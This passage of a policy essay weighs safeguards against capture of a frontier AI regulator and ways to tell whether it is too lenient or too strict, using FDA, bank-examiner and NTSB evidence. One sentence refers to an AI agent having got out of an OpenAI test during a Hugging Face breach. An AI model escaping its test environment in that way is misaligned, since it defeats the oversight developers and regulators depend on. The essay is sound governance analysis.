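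A legislature could try to insulate the regulator from both industry and the president, but voters would then have little control over it. That lack of control matters more for decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research, than for questions of fact, such as whether a filter blocks dangerous answers. One solution is to insulate the people who test models and publish the results, and leave decisions about acceptable risk to officials who answer to an elected government. That division might also survive the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

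### Appropriations or fees

A regulator depends on Congress if it is funded by annual appropriations, and on the industry if it is funded by fees. Before 1992 the FDA relied on appropriations, and its reviews were slow. A drug company now pays the FDA more than $4 million to submit a full application, and fees cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs.

The fees paid for more reviewers and made approvals faster. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that the faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs cut this by no more than 56,000 years. But the estimate of the loss covers only drugs that companies later withdrew, so it leaves out harm from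 drugs that stayed on sale. Carpenter's work on deadlines suggests that some of the faster decisions may also have been worse.

The greatest risk of capture may come from how Congress renews the FDA's user fees. The law authorizing them expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry. If an AI regulator were funded this way, with only five or six frontier developers paying, each developer would have a lot of leverage in the negotiations. A safer design would be a permanent levy, set by a formula such as a share of revenue, that gives developers no say in how the regulator spends the money. The levy would also protect the regulator from a president who wanted to underfund it. However, Congress would lose some of its power to discipline a regulator that had become wasteful or too strict.

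### Job rules and pay

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which suggests that the examiners were doing favors for future employers. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that those interested in private practice mostly seemed to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills, although the researchers could not rule out favors in some groups.

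The dominant effect probably depends on what the future employer wants. An engineer who finds a serious flaw in Larkspur's filter has shown Larkspur that she is worth hiring, but an official who decides whether that flaw justifies a halt order has more to gain from being agreeable.

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before taking certain jobs. A US bank examiner who led the supervision of a large bank, for example, generally cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving. In frontier AI, a ban on working for any developer would close off most of the best jobs in the field, and many good candidates would refuse to join the regulator. A one-year ban for officials who approve or halt models, with no ban for most testers, would deter fewer of them.

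Competitive pay would reduce the temptation without shrinking the pool of applicants. Several US financial regulators already pay above the normal civil-service scale. But no government is likely to match what the leading AI developers offer, so higher pay would help keep some staff longer but wouldn't stop them from leaving.

### Duties to publish

A regulator that has to publish its findings can't easily hide a bad test result as a favor to a developer or the president. The best evidence on publicity is about its effect on companies. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases that the US workplace-safety agency issued about serious violations. Other nearby workplaces in the same industry then committed far fewer violations. He estimated that one press release led to as much improvement as 210 inspections would.

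The evidence on regulators themselves is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Gordon and Hafer found that mine regulators became more aggressive after well-publicized disasters, though they were responding to news coverage and may have partly overreacted. To avoid rewarding only caution, a frontier AI regulator should also publish how long its reviews take and the likely losses from each delay or refusal.

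Publication has other drawbacks. A detailed account of the hole in Larkspur's filter would help people exploit it, and developers may share less with the regulator if they expect the information to be published. The law could require the regulator to publish its verdict and reasons within 30 days, while giving the technical details only to a congressional committee and an outside reviewer with security clearance. The reviewer should also check the redactions, because a regulator that decides alone what to redact can hide its mistakes.

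Registers of officials' meetings with lobbyists are cheaper, but one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected them to help only slightly. A register shows which lobbyists met officials, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

### A funded public advocate

A legislature can also pay someone to represent people whose individual stakes are too small to justify hiring a lobbyist. In many US states, such an advocate represents electricity customers and can challenge the evidence a company presents when it asks to raise its prices. Daniel Schwarcz studied similar programs and found, according to Moss and Carpenter's summary, that they work best when the advocates have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy.

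It is harder to say whom an AI advocate would represent. Electricity customers want reliable power at a low price, while the public wants both protection from dangerous models and the benefits of safe ones. An advocate who represented only potential victims would push the regulator toward refusing to approve safe models, so the law should require the office to also represent people harmed when a useful model is delayed, such as patients waiting for a treatment.

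The office might add less than its supporters hope. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and civil society groups already bring agencies a lot of published evidence. These groups lack access to confidential test results, so an advocate would be most useful with the legal right to see them. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull also argues that scattered interests organize better than capture theory predicts, because the public sees their demands as legitimate.

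### A second body with overlapping powers

If two bodies can examine the same model, a developer has to win over both. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1999 that dividing oversight makes collusion more expensive, because each regulator holds only part of the information.

Banking provides unusually good evidence on overlapping regulators because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The paper found no support for the idea that hopes of a banking job explained the difference.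 The result fits the prediction that mission affects strictness, and it shows how a second examiner can expose leniency in the first.

Giving both bodies the power to stop a model would also block more safe models. Suppose each body has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss the dangerous model falls to 9%, but the chance that at least one refuses the safe model rises to 19%. If the same president appoints the heads of both bodies, they will be more likely to make the same mistakes, so the second body will catch fewer of the first's.

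The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that even honest regulators may not understand the very complex industries they regulate. Splitting a small group of experts between two agencies could make both more dependent on the companies. This is a serious objection for frontier AI, where few people can test the leading models. A government could limit the damage by giving the second body a small team, access to all the evidence and the duty to recheck a random sample of decisions, including approvals. The second body would publish its disagreements but could not block a release.

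### A separate accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US plane crashes and other transport accidents, but it can't write safety rules or fine airlines. Congress created it inside the Transportation Department in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975, because its investigators may have to criticize the department's own regulators.

The ValuJet crash of 1996 shows why the board's independence from the FAA matters. The plane caught fire in a cargo hold that had no smoke detectors or fire-suppression system. The board had recommended both for that type of hold after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that they would cost too much. The board named the FAA's failure to require them as one of the causes of the crash, alongside the failures of the airline and its maintenance contractor. The FAA would have found that conclusion much harder to reach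 if it had been investigating its own decision. After the board's report, the FAA ordered airlines to install both systems.

The case also shows the board's main weakness, which is that the FAA could ignore its advice for eight years. The board is independent of the regulator but not necessarily of the president, who dismissed its vice chair in May 2025. No study has compared similar countries or industries with and without such a board, so its contribution to the excellent safety record of US airlines is uncertain.

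A small investigative board would suit frontier AI. The field has few serious accidents, but every developer can learn from each one. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a board could have established how the agent got out of OpenAI's test and whether officials had missed a warning. US law bars people from using the transportation board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and AI developers might speak more openly under a similar rule. The board would need the power to demand records and investigate near misses. Otherwise, it might wait years for a case while the evidence from smaller failures disappeared.

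### Ranking the safeguards

The table lists the safeguards from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Fit with an industry of a few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Second body | Alternating examiners at the same banks | Good for rechecking a sample; poor if it needs a second full staff |
| Duty to publish | Large effects on companies, less certain effects on regulators | Good, if someone independent checks the redactions |
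| Fees | Faster drug reviews, with disputed effects on safety | Good with a fixed formula; poor if developers negotiate the terms |
| Job rules and pay | Studies that point in opposite directions | Good for higher pay and short bans on senior officials; poor for long bans |
| Accident investigator | Persuasive cases, but no controlled comparison | Good, because each accident matters to every developer |
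| Public advocate | Case studies from other industries | Fair, if the advocate can see confidential results |

A duty to publish should come first, based on both evidence and fit. It costs little, works against pressure from both companies and politicians, and makes the other safeguards more effective. A small second body should come next, because it can catch mistakes that the regulator does not want to publish. The accident investigator ranks third despite weaker evidence, since it would need few staff and could criticize the regulator as well as the developer. If Congress is unlikely to provide steady funding, a formula for fees matters more than the safeguards in the bottom half of the table. Job rules and a public advocate are worth adding later, once the regulator has enough staff and makes enough decisions to justify them.

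## Telling whether a regulator is too lenient or too strict

Even a regulator with all these safeguards could make too many false approvals or false refusals. Research on banks and drugs offers three ways to check: comparing two regulators' judgments of the same firms, working out what trade-off a rule implies, and comparing what different countries approve and later withdraw. These are better measures than disasters or complaints. A lenient regulator can go years without a disaster and a careful one can be unlucky, and developers will object to a strict regulator whether or not its strictness is justified.

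### Two examiners at the same bank

Banks can choose their regulator by changing their charter, so a simple comparison of ratings is misleading. If state-supervised banks had better ratings, the state examiners might be lenient, or safer banks might prefer state supervision. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* by studying state and federal examiners who alternate every 12 or 18 months, regardless of the bank's health.

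Every examination ends with a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). The study covered 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 through 2010. On average, the same bank's rating was 0.095 points worse under a federal examiner. Because ratings rarely change, that gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's ratings over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades (3,665 of 5,946) but only 45% of the upgrades.

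The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for its liquidity. Two AI regulators would probably also disagree more about whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" than about how often a filter fails.

A gap in ratings does not show which examiner is right. The best evidence that state examiners were too lenient is that their ratings were most lenient, relative to federal ones, in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners did were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. But examiners themselves decide which banks are problem banks, by rating them 4 or 5, so harsh examiners could have produced part of that link. The study found no sign that banks lent less under federal examiners, which would have been an obvious harm from excessive strictness.

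CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to an earlier draft. It pointed out that state and federal examiners share information and often discuss ratings, so their judgments are not independent. But such discussions would normally bring the ratings closer together, so they do not explain the gap. The association's stronger objection was that a harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one. It noted that in a downturn examiners find it easier to downgrade a bank than to leave its rating alone.

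The 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of the states' leniency to capture by the industry, but later versions pointed to the local economy and scarce resources. A comparison like this can establish that one regulator is more lenient than another even when the reason is unknown.

The American and British testing institutes could each examine the same version of a frontier AI model and record a verdict before seeing the other's. They would need to vary their tests, because a developer could prepare its model for whichever institute it expected to be tougher. Some banks' reported figures similarly began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination.

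### The trade-off that a rule implies

A second method works with only one regulator. It estimates the harm from each kind of mistake, calculates the rule that would minimize total harm, and compares that with the rule in force. Like the approval cut-off, it weighs harm against benefit. It can also work in reverse, calculating how harmful each kind of mistake would have to be to justify the rule in force.

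The usual pass mark for drug trials gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best pass mark for drugs treating each of 25 leading causes of early death in the United States. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug at 0.07, the average for side effects of medical treatment. They set the harm from rejecting a drug that works at the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm to patients during the trial and from delay, and assumed that half of all candidate drugs work.

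| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useful-looking but ineffective drug | The usual 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | Too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | Too strict |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | Too lenient |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | Too lenient |

By this standard, the usual pass mark is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which support the same conclusion.

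The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% rather than 50% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best figure would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The method also evaluates only the written rule, while officials can ask for more evidence or accept less. But it shows that one regulator can be both too strict and too lenient. The 2.5% convention remains influential. In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design method it proposes is still to calibrate the trial to a fixed rate of false approvals, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

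A single limit for all AI models would have the same fault. Suppose a regulator refused every model with more than a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. That limit would be too strict for a research model worth $50 billion to the public, which has a break-even risk of 5%, and too lenient for an entertainment model worth $1 billion, which has a break-even risk of 0.1%.

The calculation would be much less reliable for AI than for drugs. Health researchers have detailed figures on how many people each disease kills and disables, while estimates of an AI catastrophe's cost could easily differ by a factor of ten, which would change the break-even risk by the same factor. The calculation would be useful mainly for making a regulator reveal its assumptions. If officials refused to approve a model worth $10 billion because of a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, they would be treating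 a dollar of harm as at least ten times as important as a dollar of benefit. Legislators could then consider whether they agreed with that weighting.

### Approval dates and withdrawals in different countries

In the 1970s, critics of the FDA argued that Americans waited longer than Britons for useful new medicines, a delay they called the drug lag. Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* compared the drugs introduced in the two countries and considered what the lag meant for patients. For a fair test, researchers also needed to know whether Britain's faster approvals let in a larger number of unsafe drugs, so *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna, 1984) compared the drugs discontinued in each country over safety concerns from 1964 to 1983.

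Safety withdrawals are too rare to show whether a regulator is too lenient or too strict. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* describes one study of 24 products that found similar patterns of withdrawal in Britain and the United States. It also describes a study of 26 products, covering 1971 to 1992, that found inconsistencies. A country that approves more drugs will withdraw more, even if it is equally careful, so researchers need to divide withdrawals by approvals. That rate has been about 2% in developed countries since the 1960s, according to *Drug safety*.

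Even a difference in rates is hard to interpret. *How safe are new drugs?* found that Canada withdrew 4.2% of the drugs it approved from 1990 to 2009, compared with 2.9% in an American study. The American figure was only 16 drugs out of 548, so seven more withdrawals would have closed the gap. A high rate could mean either that officials approve drugs carelessly or that they catch problems well afterward. In Canada, reports of side effects rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011 while prescriptions rose by 107%, yet the withdrawal rate stayed flat. Better monitoring may have hidden weaker reviews, but only the health department's internal documents could show that.

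Approval dates have a different problem, because they depend partly on when companies choose to apply. The FDA now usually reviews drugs faster than its European counterpart. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that, for cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, the median review took 200 days in the United States and 426 in Europe. But the FDA had approved 12 of the 89 drugs before their makers applied in Europe. For cancer drugs that both the United States and Australia fast-tracked, *FDA first to global follow-on* reports that companies applied in Australia a median of 324 days after they applied to the FDA. Someone who looked only at approval dates would wrongly attribute that delay to the Australian regulator.

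Review times include time that the agency does not control. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* compared approvals from 2019 to 2021 and found that the FDA's total time was 184 days shorter than the European agency's. The difference fell to 34 days when it counted only the days that agency staff spent on scientific assessment.

An AI regulator should therefore record when a developer applied, how long officials worked on the review, and how long they waited for the developer's answers. Withdrawals will be less informative than they are for drugs, because developers retire models every few months for commercial reasons and nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. A better measure would be how often a developer had to restrict a model or repair its safeguards after the regulator cleared it.

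### Why refusal rates take so long to compare

The most obvious measure of strictness is the share of models a regulator refuses. Suppose one regulator refuses 5% and another refuses 10%, and each reviews a different set of equally risky models. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher might ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size, and 5% significance, meaning no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The number of reviews each regulator needs is roughly:

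n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two refusal rates would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researcher wants to detect. This gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 reviews per regulator.

A regulator completing 30 reviews a year would need more than 14 years to reach that number. If five developers each released three models a year, there would be only 15 models to review annually, and it could take almost 29 years. By then the models, the tests and the officials would all have changed. Even drug regulators struggle to reach such numbers. *New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) reports that Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and December 2022 and approved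 257. At that pace, Health Canada would need about 11 years.

A first year with no refusals would also reveal little. A regulator that refuses 5% of models in the long run has about a 21% chance of refusing none of its first 30, and one that refuses 10% has about a 4% chance.

Two institutes would learn sooner which of them is stricter if they tested the same models, because differences between the models would no longer distort the comparison. Only the models they disagreed on would matter. If the institutes were equally strict, each would be the harsher one in about half of these disagreements, and the same institute would be harsher six times in a row only about 3% of the time. Suppose the stricter institute refuses every model the other refuses, plus another 5% of models. They would then need to share about 160 models to have an 80% chance of seeing six disagreements, which would take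 a little over five years at 30 models a year. If their refusals were unrelated, sharing models would save no time.

European drug regulators show how well this can work. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found that French and British officials issued warnings about 63 of the same safety problems, and that Britain was first in 52 of them. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, although the median difference was only 12 days, which may not have mattered much to patients.

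Comparing grades would reveal a difference in strictness even faster. If both institutes graded each model's safeguards from 1 to 5, their grades could differ even when both approved the model. If one institute graded half a point more harshly on average, and the gap varied by about one point from model to model, detecting the difference would take a little over 30 models graded by both, or about a year's work.

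### Signs available sooner

Legislators will want to know within a year or two whether their regulator is working. The signs below can appear in that time, but each can have an innocent explanation and each can be manipulated.

| Sign | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that changed a release | None in a year suggests leniency; many trivial changes suggest excessive strictness | Careful developers fix flaws before the review; others may leave an easy one for the testers to find |
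| Reviews that ran out of time | Leniency if the model may then go on sale; excessive strictness if it may not | Officials can call a thin review complete; developers can cause delay by answering slowly |
| Near misses reported | Few reports, while outsiders keep finding problems, suggest leniency | More reports may reflect better reporting, not more danger; heavy fines encourage silence |
| Unexplained reversals | Pressure from a developer if a refusal becomes an approval; panic or politics if an approval becomes a refusal | The reason may be secret; officials can invent one afterward |
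| Delays without a stated risk | Excessive strictness | The cause may be a staff shortage; officials can cite a vague risk or declare the submission incomplete |

Some of these signs are harder to fake when someone outside the regulator records them. An outside inspector could log each draft decision and its reasons before senior officials or the White House see it, which would expose a reversal like those reported in June 2026. For near misses, the inspector could take incidents that journalists or security researchers uncovered and check how many the developers had already reported. Reviews that finish just before a deadline are also worth rechecking, because drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines had a higher rate of safety problems.

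A government could also test the regulator with models whose faults it already knows. Suppose an outside team gave the testers 20 versions of Larkspur's model, ten with a hidden hole in the filter and ten with the hole repaired, without saying which were which. If the testers cleared four of the faulty versions and rejected one of the sound ones, the team would have an estimate of both kinds of error within weeks. The estimate would be rough with only 20 versions, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The testers would also have to believe they were doing an ordinary review, or they might work harder than usual.
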